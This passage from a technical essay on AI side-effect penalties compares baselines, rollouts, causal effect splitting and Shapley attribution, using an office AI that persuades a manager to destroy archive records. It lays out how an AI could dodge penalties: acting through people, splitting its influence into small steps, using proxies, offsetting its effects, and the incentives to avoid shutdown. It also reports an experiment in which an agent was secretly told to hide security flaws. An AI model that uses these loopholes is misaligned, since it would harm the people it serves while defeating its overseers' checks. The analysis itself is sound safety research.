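The robot gains 0.05 by giving up moves it was never going to make. Armstrong states without qualification that blocking is better than either route, but this depends on γ. A 31-turn block beats the short route only if γ is below about 0.91. At γ = 0.996, the value Turner and colleagues used in their experiments, the penalty for the block would be about three times that for the short route. The example proves that such an incentive can exist, but not that it is common.

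The calculation above uses the stepwise inaction baseline, but Armstrong's post also briefly extends the argument to the initial inaction and initial-state baselines. Under both of those, the imagined robot stays where it began, so the real one incurs a penalty of p · |γ⁷ − γⁿ| whenever it is n steps from the red button. The real robot gains if it can easily make sure that it could never reach the button in fewer than seven turns.

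*Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?*, a follow-up post, attributes the inconsistency to measuring what the AI could achieve if it acted as well as possible, and not to the stepwise baseline, even though that baseline starts afresh at every step. A penalty that depends only on the previous state and the current one is an ordinary reward function, and it gives the AI no reason to bind its later self.

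The archive loophole therefore doesn't require the AI's preferences to be inconsistent over time. When the measure counts only records, the one-step penalty makes shifting the baseline early the better plan throughout. The AI prefers to persuade the manager at step 0 and still has no reason to cancel that plan at step 3.

Armstrong calls the consistency of such penalties only approximate, because the distinction between actions and states depends partly on notation. A designer could describe the blocked robot as having fewer actions or as being in a state where "south" does nothing. Under the second description, the robot is formally consistent but would still put itself in that state. A reader of *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?* asked whether free actions exist at all. If a robot can break its own legs, the formal model ought to list that among its actions.

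In an office, the AI might obtain a similar restriction by sending a message. Suppose the decision about the second archive is ten steps away, and the AI plans to recommend the manager who would agree to half of its requests. If it waits until the decision to recommend him, it incurs a penalty of 0.5 for the influence it gains. If it first gets him to promise to take no more advice from it about archives, it gives up only influence it might have had ten steps later, so the penalty is 0.5 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.17. Its later recommendation then carries no penalty, as long as he keeps his promise and leaves the second archive alone.

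## Changing the baseline or the way charges add up

The manager's promise escapes the penalty for the same reason his signature on the contract does: each comparison starts from a world that already contains it. A designer can prevent this by using the initial inaction baseline, which compares the office with how it would be if the AI had never written to the manager.

### A manager who never got the message

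In a 20-step episode, the records are gone from step 4 to step 20. In the baseline, the manager receives no advice, never signs and keeps his archive, so the penalty is 1 at each of those 17 steps, even without rollouts. Ignoring discounting, persuading him yields 10 − 17β, which is no longer worthwhile once β exceeds about 0.59. Destroying the records at step 0 yields 10 − 20β. The 3β difference is reasonable because persuasion leaves the records intact for three more steps.

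On a common scale, the total is the same as with exact rollouts. If the episode never ended and γ were 0.9, the discounted penalties, multiplied by 1 − γ, would add up to

(1 − γ) · (γ⁴ + γ⁵ + γ⁶ + …) = γ⁴ = 0.656

This matches the discounted total that the accounting identity gives for the message.

The two methods need different forecasts, though. A rollout has to predict how the manager will respond to the message, and nothing later corrects a mistaken forecast. With initial inaction, the designer can observe the manager's response and only has to simulate what the manager would have done without the message. If the manager signs and the movers come, the penalty starts at step 4 whatever anyone predicted.

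The penalty still misses losses that occur after the episode ends. If the contract sets the destruction for step 21, the records are intact in all 20 comparisons and the total penalty is 0. A pair of rollouts from the last step would detect the loss. The rollout value is 0.1 in the actual office and 1 in the baseline, so the penalty would be 0.9.

### What the longer comparison costs

The initial inaction baseline brings back offsetting, which made an agent return a rescued vase to the conveyor belt in the Vase experiment. An AI can also offset its effects through a person. Suppose the disposal firm only stores the records, and the measure counts records in the building. The AI collects its reward of 10 at step 4, when the floor is free, and then advises the manager to bring everything back. If the records return at step 5, the AI is penalized only once. With a β of 0.5, it ends up with 9.5,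 compared with 1.5 if the floor stays free. The manager pays for two removals and gains no floor space.

The penalty also grows with everything that people do differently because the AI exists. Suppose that at each step the AI's work causes one small, lasting and harmless change, such as a different supplier or a meeting on another day, and that each change counts for 0.05. The stepwise baseline with rollouts counts each one once, so 20 changes add up to 1. Initial inaction counts each change again at every later step:

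| Length of episode | Penalty for harmless changes | Penalty for losing the records |
|---|---|---|
| 20 steps | 10.5 | 17 |
| 200 steps | 1,005 | 197 |

In the longer episode, the AI's penalty for the harmless changes was five times its penalty for the archive. A β low enough to let the AI work would hardly protect the records, and a higher β would give the AI a reason to stop people from changing their habits, which is the problem Turner calls clinginess.

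Lindner and colleagues distinguish typical actions, which an agent uses for many tasks, from atypical ones such as firing a weapon. A penalty that reacts strongly to atypical actions may do no harm, but if it reacts strongly to typical ones, the agent can't do its work. Writing to people is one of the most typical actions of an office AI. Lindner and colleagues add that the problem gets worse as agents get better at predicting the detailed consequences of their actions, because they foresee more differences.

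Chance causes another difficulty. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* describes a person who walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent should leave the person alone in those cases and avoid breaking the vase itself in the other 90%. An average over both cases is the wrong baseline for getting this behavior. Suppose the manager has a 10% chance of clearing the archive at step 4 on his own initiative. The average baseline count is then 0.9 from step 4 on. If he does clear it, an AI that never contacted him incurs a penalty of 0.9 at each of 17 steps, or 15.3 in total. The AI's expected penalty for not contacting him is therefore 1.53, which it could avoid by talking him out of clearing the archive.

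The paper responds by comparing each history with a baseline in which chance events turn out the same way, so the manager clears the archive in both or in neither. A simulator can do this by reusing its random numbers, but according to the paper, it is unclear how to do it outside a simulator. The paper's proof that the method gives no incentive to interfere covers only deterministic worlds. The stepwise baseline avoids this problem because doing nothing leads to the same range of futures on both sides of the comparison.

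### Taking advice back

Despite these drawbacks, initial inaction has one clear advantage in giving the AI a reason to correct a mistake. Suppose another department takes over the archive room at step 1, so clearing it will no longer earn the AI anything. The contract is still in force, but the AI can get the manager to cancel it.

Under the stepwise baseline with rollouts, the AI has already incurred a penalty of 0.729 for its message. The penalty for cancelling the contract depends on the difference between an archive that survives forever, which has a rollout value of 1, and one that lasts for steps 2 and 3, which has a value of 0.19. If the measure counts gains as well as losses, cancelling adds 0.81 and brings the total to 1.539, so the AI does better to let the movers come. If the measure counts only losses, cancelling adds no penalty but doesn't remove the earlier one, so the AI is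 indifferent. Under the initial inaction baseline, the AI incurs a penalty of 17β if it leaves the contract in place and none if it cancels.

Krakovna's road example, from the post she published as Vika, has the same structure. Rollouts detect the collision with the pedestrian, but the agent is penalized when it accelerates, and the penalty is the same whether or not it later brakes. The penalty therefore has no influence on what the agent does at the crossing. Her example of the front door left open on the way to the shop works the same way.

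One possible remedy is to use signed differences, so that the refund for cancelling exactly offsets the penalty for the message. But if the manager had signed the contract without any advice, the AI would receive the same refund for talking him out of it, and so would be rewarded for interfering. To prevent that, the designer would have to limit refunds to losses that the AI caused, and identifying those losses requires a comparison with a history in which the AI did nothing.

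### Rewarding the AI while the task stays done

Krakovna proposed keeping the initial inaction baseline and changing the task reward to prevent harmful offsetting. In the vase example, the agent would receive a reward of 1 in every state where the vase is whole, instead of a single reward for lifting it off the belt. The agent would then lose future reward if it put the vase back. She argues that we can't expect a task reward to list everything an agent should avoid, but can reasonably expect it to cover what the task is meant to achieve.

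*Future Tasks* recommends the same combination and gives a way of measuring what the AI's actions cost. At each step, the agent imagines that its present job has ended and that it has to bring about some other state of the world, chosen at random. One imaginary agent starts from the actual state and needs n steps to reach the new goal. Another starts from the initial inaction baseline and needs n′ steps. In a deterministic world, the real agent's extra reward for that goal is

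γ^max(n, n′)

An effect that makes the goal harder to reach increases n and lowers this reward. If n′ is 2 and n rises from 2 to 5, the reward falls from 0.81 to 0.59. If the goal is out of reach in the baseline, the reward is zero whatever the agent does, so the agent gains nothing by preventing changes that would have happened anyway.

In the archive, a future task that needs the records becomes impossible at step 4 in the actual office but stays possible in the baseline, so the AI loses that part of its reward. But before step 4, the imaginary agent could still get the contract cancelled. If the episode ended at step 3, the AI would therefore lose very little, even though nobody was going to cancel the contract and the movers would arrive at step 4.

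The paper tested the method in gridworlds where the agent had to collect coins or reach a goal. With the baseline and exact calculations, the agent caused no side effects and left the sushi alone. Without the baseline, it took the sushi in every episode. In the largest puzzle, the exact method ran out of memory, and an agent using a neural network approximation averaged 1.04 side effects per episode, compared with 3 for an agent without the extra reward. The results support using the baseline to prevent interference, but they don't show that it handles delayed effects better than stepwise inaction, because the experiments included neither the stepwise baseline nor the front door example.

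Lindner and colleagues raise three objections to rewarding every state in which the task stays done. One is that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also outweigh the penalty for damage. Suppose the AI receives a reward of r at each step while the archive floor is clear. The penalty per step is β if the records are stored elsewhere and 2β if they are destroyed, because they are then missing from both the building and the world. To stop the AI from bringing stored records back, r has to exceed β. But if r exceeds 2β and no warehouse is available, the AI gains by having the records destroyed. The designer therefore has to set r between β and 2β, and this range would be narrower if the penalties for storage and destruction were closer together.

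They also point out that many tasks have no finished state. An office AI that answers letters earns its reward a little at a time, and no state of the office marks the job as complete. The remaining objection is that rewarding an AI at every step gives it a reason to avoid shutdown. An AI that earns its whole reward at step 4 has nothing left to gain by staying on, but one that earns r at every step loses twelve steps of reward if someone switches it off at step 8. This is a serious drawback for a safety measure, and the attainable utility penalty was designed partly to avoid it.

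As an alternative, Lindner and colleagues suggest using a causal graph of the task. The AI could undo anything except the consequences of reaching its goal. It could then cancel a harmful contract, because the contract comes before the free floor in the chain of causes, but it could not remove the desks that people later put on that floor. The suggestion covers only tasks with a definite goal, and for an office the graph would have to include people's decisions.

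### Baselines between the two

A designer could also look back more than one step without going back to the start. Suppose the baseline is the state that would have followed if the AI had done nothing for the last k steps. The message is outside this window after step k, and the records disappear at step 4, so the penalty applies from step 4 to step k. It totals 7 if k is 10, 1 if k is 4, and zero if k is 3 or less. The AI can still use the loophole, but it needs a contract with a longer notice period. This baseline also limits offsetting, because the AI can avoid at most k penalties by undoing its work.

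Another option is to add the initial inaction penalty, multiplied by a weight w, to the stepwise penalty with rollouts. In the archive this gives 0.729 + 17w. The longer the episode, the smaller w must be to prevent offsetting. On the vase belt, returning the vase has a stepwise penalty of 1, counting the break as immediate, while leaving it in safety adds a penalty of w at each remaining step. Offsetting therefore has the lower total penalty if w is above 0.1 with ten steps left, or above 0.01 with a hundred. In the archive, a weight of 0.01 adds only 0.17 to the penalty.

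Krakovna describes a hybrid that restarts the initial inaction baseline from the current state whenever the agent receives a task reward. The AI in the archive gets its reward at step 4, so if the comparison comes just before the restart, it incurs one penalty of 1 and none afterwards. The hybrid prevents offsetting because the completed task becomes part of the new baseline. But a harmful contract can become part of it too. If the floor is free at step 4 and the firm destroys the stored records at step 21, the new baseline already includes that loss, so the AI isn't penalized for it after the restart. Krakovna would therefore still run rollouts at each restart and at the end of the episode. The hybrid also assumes that rewards are rare. If the AI earned one at every step, the baseline would restart at every step, which would make it the stepwise baseline.

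The table gives the total penalties in the archive, counting gains and losses, without discounting between steps. The sum uses a w of 1.

| Baseline | Contract left in place | Contract cancelled at step 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Stepwise with rollouts | 0.729 | 1.539 |
| Four steps back | 1 | 1 |
| Ten steps back | 7 | 1 |
| Initial inaction | 17 | 0 |
| Sum of stepwise with rollouts and initial inaction | 17.729 | 1.539 |
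| Restart at each reward | 1 | 0 |

The baselines that look back a fixed number of steps still penalize a cancellation once, when the window includes the cancellation but no longer the message. A ten-step window is long enough that cancelling is still the better choice. Krakovna's post supports the hybrid with worked examples and reports no experiments, so these figures show what the rules imply, not how a trained agent would behave.

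In the comments, a reader suggested judging each option, braking or driving on, by how much it would change the current state. In the archive example, this would penalize the loss at step 4 even though the AI was idle, because the records were there at step 3. Turner liked the idea but said it creates strong incentives to avoid shutdown. An AI that is running and able to stay on would count being switched off as a large change. The comparison would also penalize the AI for whatever the manager decided by himself.

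### Limits per step and running totals

With all of these baselines, the AI weighs a penalty against its reward. A designer might instead block any action whose penalty exceeds 0.1. Suppose the AI sends nine messages before the manager decides, and each raises the chance that he will sign by 0.1. Ignoring differences in timing, each message has a penalty of 0.1 × 0.729, or 0.073, and is allowed. Together they raise his chance of signing to 0.9 and have a total penalty of 0.656, so a single message with the same effect would have been blocked.

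A running budget closes this gap. With a total allowance of 0.3, the first four messages use 0.292 and the system blocks the fifth, which leaves the chance of signing at 0.4. An ordinary penalty already adds up this way, since nine small deductions reduce the AI's reward as much as one large deduction.

Two papers from May 2026 apply related ideas to current AI agents. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, start from the attainable utility penalty but replace its goals with scores from a panel of overseers, which can be weaker AI models. The penalty for an action is the sum of the differences between each overseer's score for it and for a cautious baseline action. The system then adjusts β after every step:

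βₜ₊₁ = βₜ + η · (ℓₜ − α)

Here ℓₜ is the observed loss (between 0 and 1), α is the average loss the designer will accept, and η sets the size of the adjustment. A harmful step raises β and a harmless one lowers it. Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss eventually falls to α or below, even if an adversary chooses the situations.

In their coding experiment, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent wrote three patches for each of 300 software problems. Half the time, it had secret instructions to hide a security flaw in the most thorough one. Ten calls to the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 scored each patch. With a target of 5%, the system accepted a flawed patch in 5.0% of cases, compared with 55.0% without oversight. The share of problems solved fell from 29.0% to 14.3%, only slightly above the 12.0% from always choosing the least thorough patch. The safety result is strong, but the problems were independent,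 so accepting one patch did not change the baseline for the next.

That matters because the proof assumes that the baseline action never causes a loss. In the archive, the AI is idle when the records disappear. If the loss counts against that step, β rises, but no value of β can make the AI safer because it is already doing nothing. If the loss doesn't count because the AI was idle, β falls. Overman and Bayati do allow feedback to arrive up to D steps late, which adds D/(t + 1) to their bound on the average loss over the first t + 1 steps. Someone who traced the loss back to the message could therefore report it against step 0. With a delay of four steps in a 20-step episode, the extra allowance is 0.2, four times a target of 0.05.

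The method also limits how often losses occur, not their total severity. One destroyed archive in 20 steps is a loss rate of exactly 5%. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method is less suitable for very rare catastrophes. They don't discuss an agent that divides its influence among several actions.

*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) deals with splitting directly. It treats each action with outside effects as something to insure. The price is the predicted risk after the action minus the predicted risk after a safe default. A contract fixes the default in advance so that the operator can't choose a convenient one later. For sending an email, the default is saving a draft. The system would therefore compare the AI's message to the manager with a draft he never sees, and the price would include his response if the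 model predicted it. The system allows an action only if a cautious estimate of its price fits within the remaining budget, and then subtracts that estimate from the budget.

To prevent splitting, Chen prices each action by how far it moves a running measure of exposure, E:

price = Φ(E after the action) − Φ(E before the action)

Neighbouring terms cancel when the penalties are added, so the total depends only on where E starts and ends. If E is the manager's chance of signing and Φ(E) is 0.729 · E, nine small messages incur a total penalty of 0.656, the same as one large message. If Φ(E) is E², the penalty is 0.01 for the first message and 0.17 for the ninth, but the total is 0.81 however the AI divides its influence.

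Actions that reduce risk do not restore any of the budget, so an AI would get none back by withdrawing its advice. If the system was unsure of the withdrawal's effect and cautiously assigned it a small charge, an AI with no budget left could not send the withdrawal at all.

The cancellation only works if the system can observe E before setting the charge for the next action, and nobody can observe a manager's chance of signing. Chen also limits the result to actions that the contract counts together. An AI might still avoid the charge by opening a new session, relabelling an action or working through a proxy agent, so the contract needs separate rules against these. Chen's companion paper, *Insuring Every Action* (2026), reports that stress tests of an earlier version found that refunds could be split and that a proxy could be used to get round the controls. A stricter version closed both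 gaps by adding up exposure across related actions and applying the same rules to proxy calls.

Those rules suit software that passes on an instruction, but a manager can listen to the AI's advice and still make up his own mind. If the contract counts his signature as the AI's action, the AI is penalized for a decision that was partly his. If it counts the signature as his alone, the AI can avoid the penalty by acting through him.

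## Measuring the effect that passes through other people's decisions

If a contract treats the manager's signature as either his own act or the AI's, the whole loss is assigned to one of them. Causal analysis allows a finer measurement by splitting the effect of the AI's message into parts, according to the route each part takes to the records.

### Direct and indirect effects in the archive

Researchers draw causes as a graph in which an arrow means that one thing directly affects another. The graph for the archive is short:

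message → manager's decision → records

An arrow runs directly from the AI's action to the records if the AI destroys them itself, but not if it only sends the message, because a message can't destroy records on its own.

A direct effect is easy to isolate, because the analyst can hold everything in between constant. As Pearl (2013) explains in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, a paper first presented in 2001, this doesn't work for indirect effects outside linear models. His solution lets the variable in between take the value it would have had after a different action. Let L(a, b) be the loss when the AI takes action a but the manager decides as he would have after action b. L is 1 if the records are gone after step 4 and 0 if they are intact. Then

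total effect = L(a, a) − L(noop, noop)

direct effect = L(a, noop) − L(noop, noop)

indirect effect = L(noop, a) − L(noop, noop)

If the AI sent the message but the manager behaved as if he had heard nothing, the records would survive, so the direct effect of the message is 0. If the AI sent nothing but the manager signed as if he had read the message, the records would be lost, so the indirect effect is 1. Using rollout values instead gives total and indirect effects of 0.729 each, and the direct effect is still 0.

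A penalty on direct effects alone would therefore penalize the AI by 1 for shredding the records and by 0 for persuading the manager, so the original loophole would remain. Turner's second formula from 2018 has this fault because subtracting L(noop, a) also removes the part of the effect that passes through the human.

### Two sufficient causes

The direct and indirect effects add up to the total when the AI uses only one route, but they may not when it uses both at once. Suppose the AI sends the message and also sets its own machines to shred the records at step 4. Either action would be enough to destroy them. Or suppose the AI sends the message and unlocks the archive, which the movers can't otherwise enter, so the records are lost only if it does both.

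| What the AI does at step 0 | Total effect | Direct effect | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends the message | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Destroys the records itself | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Sends the message and sets its machines for step 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sends the message and unlocks the door | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Penalizing the sum of the two parts would count the machines twice and the unlocked door not at all. The second error is the dangerous one, because an AI could look for plans in which neither part does harm alone.

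*Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) describes how to make the parts add up to the total effect. The designer measures one part from the noop, as above, and the other with the first already in place. But whichever the designer measures first, the machines or the manager's signature, accounts for the whole loss, and the other adds nothing. The designer doesn't have to choose an order if the penalty is on the total effect, since the total is 1 in every row.

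Even the total effect fails when the second sufficient cause lies outside the AI. Suppose two AIs both write to the manager, and either message alone would have persuaded him. If only one message were removed, he would still have signed, so each message has a total effect of 0 and neither AI is penalized for the archive. A designer can fix this by idling both AIs in the baseline, but only if the designer runs both.

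### Separating people's responses from the environment

*Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2023) studies a case in which an AI suggests treatments for a patient with sepsis and a clinician can override them. If a different suggestion would have saved the patient, the reason may be that the suggested treatment was better, or that it was no better but would have prompted the clinician to override it.

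To separate these explanations, they compare three imagined worlds:

1. The AI makes the alternative suggestion, and everyone responds to it.
2. The AI makes its original suggestion, and everyone responds to that.
3. The AI makes its original suggestion, but the clinician acts as in the first world. The AI's later actions are those of the second world.

The agent-specific effect, the part that passes through the clinician, is the difference in outcome between the third world and the second. A simpler method would be to freeze the AI's later actions throughout and look only at how the clinician responds. That method misses the effect that passes through a clinician who ignores the suggestions and takes over whenever the patient becomes critical. With everything else frozen, the patient's condition never changes, so the clinician's behaviour doesn't change either, and the measured effect is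 always 0. In the first of the three worlds, the patient's condition can change and the clinician can react to it.

Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, extend this to a complete split of an action's effect. Their question looks backward: given what happened, how different would the outcome have been after another action? Let f be the action that the agent actually took and c the alternative. Let Y(a, b) be the outcome when the agent takes action a but all later decisions are those that would have followed action b. In this notation, their result is

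Y(c, c) − Y(f, f) = [Y(f, c) − Y(f, f)] + [Y(c, c) − Y(f, c)]

The first bracket is the part of the effect that passes through later decisions, and the second is the part that passes through the environment. Y(f, c) cancels and the equation fixes the order of measurement, so the two parts always add up to the total effect.

In the archive example, f is the message, c is silence, and Y is 1 if the records survive. With the message, the records are lost, so Y(f, f) is 0. If the AI had sent the message but the manager had decided as though it hadn't, the records would have survived, so Y(f, c) is 1. They would also have survived if the AI had stayed silent, so Y(c, c) is 1. The whole effect of 1 therefore passes through the manager's decision. If the AI had destroyed the records itself, the whole effect would instead pass through the environment.

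The split also handles the two awkward cases, assigning the loss to the environment when the AI's machines are set to shred the records anyway, and to the manager when the AI has unlocked the door.

### Sharing the effect among several people

When several agents respond, Triantafyllou and colleagues divide the first bracket among them by Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint result. In the archive, the calculation switches the agents one at a time from what they did to what they would have done if the AI had stayed silent. It records how much each switch changes the outcome, then averages over every order of switching. In symbols, agent j receives

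φⱼ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [E(S ∪ {j}) − E(S)]

Here n is the number of agents, S runs over every group that excludes j, and E(S) is the effect that passes through group S alone. The shares always add up to the whole. Agents who make no difference get nothing, and agents who make the same difference get the same share.

The results for the archive depend heavily on whom the model counts as an agent:

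| Agents in the model | Effect through each agent alone | Shapley shares |
|---|---|---|
| Manager only | 1 | 1 |
| Manager and movers | Manager 0, movers 1 | Manager 0, movers 1 |
| Two managers, each of whom signs a contract after reading the message | 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Manager, and the AI when it later shreds the records just as the movers are due | 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

The method works best in the bottom two rows, where changing either agent's behaviour alone would not have saved the records but the Shapley values still add up to the full loss.

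The second row shows how the method can mislead. Once the movers count as agents, the manager's share drops to zero because he never touches the records. If he hadn't signed but the movers had come anyway, the effect would have been the same. So the method attributes the whole effect to the movers, even though the manager hired them.

### What the experiments found

The same thing happened in the paper's gridworld experiment. A language model, the Planner, told two smaller agents which coloured objects to collect and where to deliver them. Both agents originally carried pink objects. When the researchers forced the second agent to pick up a green one instead, the Planner sent it to the green delivery point. Yet the effect through later decisions was attributed entirely to the second agent. The Planner's share was zero because it could only give instructions, and the first agent's was zero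 because it hadn't reacted.

In another test, the researchers instead changed the Planner's instruction so that it told the second agent to pick up the green object. The total effect was the same as before, but all of it now passed through the second agent's response rather than the environment. This matches the archive example, with a software agent in place of the manager, and confirms that a penalty restricted to effects through the environment would miss an AI that works by giving instructions. The test used only one scenario, repeated with five random seeds, and the second agent was trained to obey.

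The sepsis experiment used a simulator in which the AI recommended one of eight treatments at each step and the clinician could replace it with another. In one case where treatment failed, a different choice by the clinician at step 10 would have given the patient an 82% chance of successful treatment. About 46% of this effect passed through later decisions by the AI and the clinician, and 54% through the patient's condition. The AI's decisions accounted for more of the 46% than the clinician's did. Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest that if the clinician couldn't be expected to foresee the AI's responses, the clinician should bear 73.5% of the blame for the choice.

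They then generated 600 failed treatments and tested every alternative action. In 8,728 cases, the alternative would have raised the chance of success by at least 80 percentage points. The sum of the separate effects through the AI and through the clinician differed from their joint effect by up to 95%, whereas the Shapley shares always added up to it.

The clinician's share fell as their trust in the AI rose, and it reached zero at complete trust, because a fully trusting clinician in the simulator never overrides anything and so never acts differently. An equally trusting manager in the archive is assigned the whole effect, because nobody there acts on the AI's advice until he signs. Two people who defer equally to an AI can therefore get opposite shares, depending on whether its proposals take effect by default. A designer who used the shares to set a penalty would have to allow for this.

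### Turner's guess about Shapley values

Turner ended his 2018 post by guessing that a better formula, if one existed, would either use something like the Shapley value or give the human different information in the simulated worlds. The later work fits the first half of his guess only loosely. Triantafyllou and colleagues divide the effect of one action among the agents who respond to it. Turner wanted to know how much of the outcome the AI itself was responsible for, which requires including the AI as one of the players.

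Suppose the players are the AI and the manager. The value of a group is the loss that occurs when its members behave as they did and everyone else takes their default action. The AI's behaviour is to send the message, and the manager's is to follow the AI's advice, which he ignores by default. Neither causes a loss alone, because the manager ignores the message in the first case and receives no advice in the second. Together they cause a loss of 1, so each gets a share of 0.5.

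The AI's penalty for the message would then be 0.365, not 0.729. With matching discount factors, persuasion would stay worthwhile up to a β of 20, whereas shredding the records stops being worthwhile at 10. The gap grows with the number of people involved, so this penalty would give the AI an incentive to route its plans through more people. If the contract needed approval from three managers who all followed the AI's advice, there would be four equal players, and the limit would be 40.

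The result also depends on how the modeller describes the manager's behaviour. If the modeller describes it as signing the contract rather than following advice, the manager alone causes the loss and the AI's share is zero. The mathematics doesn't determine which description to use.

Shapley values do help when two AIs each send a message that would have been enough on its own. If we treat the manager as part of the environment and the AIs as the players, each AI gets half of the loss, whereas the total effect gave both zero. Turner guessed correctly that the Shapley value can settle a case that simple comparisons can't, but it doesn't remove the incentive to work through other people.

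### Cutting the path out of the reward

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) changes the agent's reward instead of adding a penalty. It calls some parts of the world "delicate", such as a person's political beliefs, because it is hard to write a good reward for them and deliberate influence can easily damage them. The agent learns to maximize only the part of its reward that doesn't pass through anything delicate.

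To evaluate an action, the designer simulates its consequences but gives the delicate variables the values they would have had after a default action. The simulation therefore ignores the action's influence on those variables, whether direct or through the rest of the world. In the archive example, the simulated manager would not react to the message, or to the damp if the AI let the archive room get damp so that he would want to clear it.

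The approach builds on a test by Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*. An agent can have an incentive to control something only if the causal graph contains a path from the agent's decision through that thing to its reward. The archive contains such a path:

message → manager's decision → free floor → reward

If the designer cuts the first arrow when calculating the reward, the message no longer adds to the reward, so the AI has no motive to persuade the manager. But cutting the same arrow when calculating the penalty encourages persuasion, because the penalty was the only thing discouraging it. The table gives the value of each plan, assuming a reward of 10 for the free floor, a loss of 1 and no discounting.

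| Reward counts the path through the manager | Penalty counts the path through the manager | Value of persuading him | Value of destroying the records directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 10 − β | 10 − β |
| Yes | No | 10 | 10 − β |
| No | Yes | −β | 10 − β |
| No | No | 0 | 10 − β |

The second row shows the archive loophole. In the third row, persuasion is a bad plan for any positive β, and a β above 10 also stops the AI from destroying the records itself. In the fourth row, the AI has no reason to persuade the manager, but it also has no reason to avoid persuading the manager by accident.

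However, the method gives the AI no credit for useful advice. If its job were to remind the manager to renew the lease, the simulated manager would ignore the reminder, and the AI would get no credit for sending it. The method therefore suits an AI that can do its work without influencing anyone's decisions, which an office assistant often can't do.

### How the objective worked in simulation

Farquhar and colleagues tested the idea in a small world where an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but a person is in the way, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushed the person in and took the short way. An agent whose reward treated the person's position as delicate took the long way, but if the person ended up in the river by accident, it took the short way. An AI with this objective would likewise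 use a contract that the manager had already signed, but it would not have written to him to get one.

A larger simulation tested recommendation systems that earn clicks from users whose interests drift toward whatever they see. The researchers treated users' preferences, but not their loyalty to the site, as delicate. They tried three ways of filling in the preferences: keeping them at their starting values, simulating them under random recommendations, and applying a simple rule for their drift. Compared with ordinary training, all three slowed the change in users' preferences with little loss of accuracy.

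Some drift remained in every version, and even completely random recommendations caused it. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that removing the motive is safe only if the delicate thing is also stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. They hypothesize that political beliefs may be fairly stable because people already hear arguments from many directions.

A reader's example under *Counterfactual control incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021) shows the effect of the cut. A site suggests up to five posts in turn, and a visitor who doesn't click on one leaves. Visitors click on a cat post half the time. They click on a first panda post only 40% of the time, but anyone who does becomes fond of pandas and clicks on all the rest. Five panda posts bring 2 clicks on average and five cat posts about 0.97, so an ordinary agent shows pandas. If its reward is calculated as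 if tastes stayed the same, the panda posts count for only about 0.66 clicks, and it shows cats.

Armstrong and Gorman's example is less favourable. A game company's AI chooses opponents for new players and earns more when they buy expensive items. Two swords are equally good, but a player who loses to someone with the flashier one may come to overrate it. Removing the player's ranking of the swords from the reward works if the ranking is independent of everything else that makes players buy. If the ranking is correlated with something still in the reward, such as what the player learns about the game, the AI can act as though it were manipulating the ranking. In the comments, the researchers behind the original proposal agreed that removing the incentive doesn't rule out influence as a side effect. They have since renamed the incentive an "instrumental control incentive" to make the distinction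 clear.

The same thing could happen in the archive. Suppose the AI also earns reward when staff read its monthly report to the end, and they are more likely to finish a lively attack on paper records than a balanced summary. The AI would write the attack even if the manager's decision were removed from its reward, and the manager might sign a contract after reading it. A penalty on the total effect would still apply to the report, so there is good reason to keep the path through the manager in the penalty.

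### What no experiment can measure

Each of these methods needs a causal graph and a model of how the manager decides, so mistakes in predicting his decisions distort the results, as they do in rollouts. Splitting an effect also requires facts that we can't get from any experiment. To measure the direct effect of a message, for example, someone would have to observe a manager who has read it but decides as though he hadn't.

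Medical statisticians met this problem first. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) describes the question of how much quitting smoking affects heart attacks other than through high blood pressure. Pearl's formula for the answer needs stronger independence assumptions than the causal graph alone provides. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that beyond a single time step, experiments can't determine the effects in their method. A simulator can determine them because it can rerun the same case with one thing changed.

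Judging one particular case after the event is harder still. Suppose experiments show that 60% of managers sign after reading the message and 10% sign without it. The message raises the chance by 50 points on average, and a penalty on the total effect, set before the AI writes, needs nothing more. But suppose a manager has read the message and signed, and someone asks whether he would have signed anyway. The experiments are compatible with several answers:

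| Assumption | Chance that he would have signed anyway | Loss due to the message |
|---|---|---|
| The message never puts anyone off signing | 1 in 6 | 0.83 |
| The two decisions are unrelated | 1 in 10 | 0.90 |
| The message puts off everyone who would have signed without it | 0 | 1 |

Triantafyllou and colleagues settle such questions by assuming noise monotonicity. Here, this means that each manager has a fixed inclination to sign, and if one manager would sign in a given situation, any manager more inclined to sign would too. The message lowers the inclination needed, so anyone who would have signed without it also signs with it, as in the first row. The assumption is compatible with any experimental result, so no experiment can confirm it. The 2024 paper repeated its analysis in the sepsis simulator with five other versions of the assumption and reached similar conclusions. That is reassuring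 about the simulator, but a manager who resents being told what to do may well refuse because the AI asked.

Computing the shares is a smaller problem. The computation needed for exact Shapley values grows exponentially with the number of agents, but sampling methods reduce it considerably.

To draw the graph, the designer also has to make non-technical choices about where one person's decision ends and another's begins, and about which of the manager's beliefs count as delicate. Farquhar and colleagues call the second a complicated ethical decision, and their method requires the designer to have already made it.

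## Which kinds of influence an AI should answer for

Turner faced the same ethical decision in 2018. He suspected that any formula that stopped an AI from acting through people would also give it a reason to control them.

### The trade-off between clinginess and scapegoating

Turner's argument has four premises:

1. People respond to what an AI does, and some of their responses change the world.
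2. If the penalty includes those responses, the AI can lower it by keeping people from responding. This is clinginess.
3. If the penalty leaves them out, the AI can bring about the same changes through people at no cost. Turner calls this scapegoating.
4. A penalty could avoid both faults by including some responses and leaving out others, but nobody has a rule for separating them that doesn't rely on value judgements.

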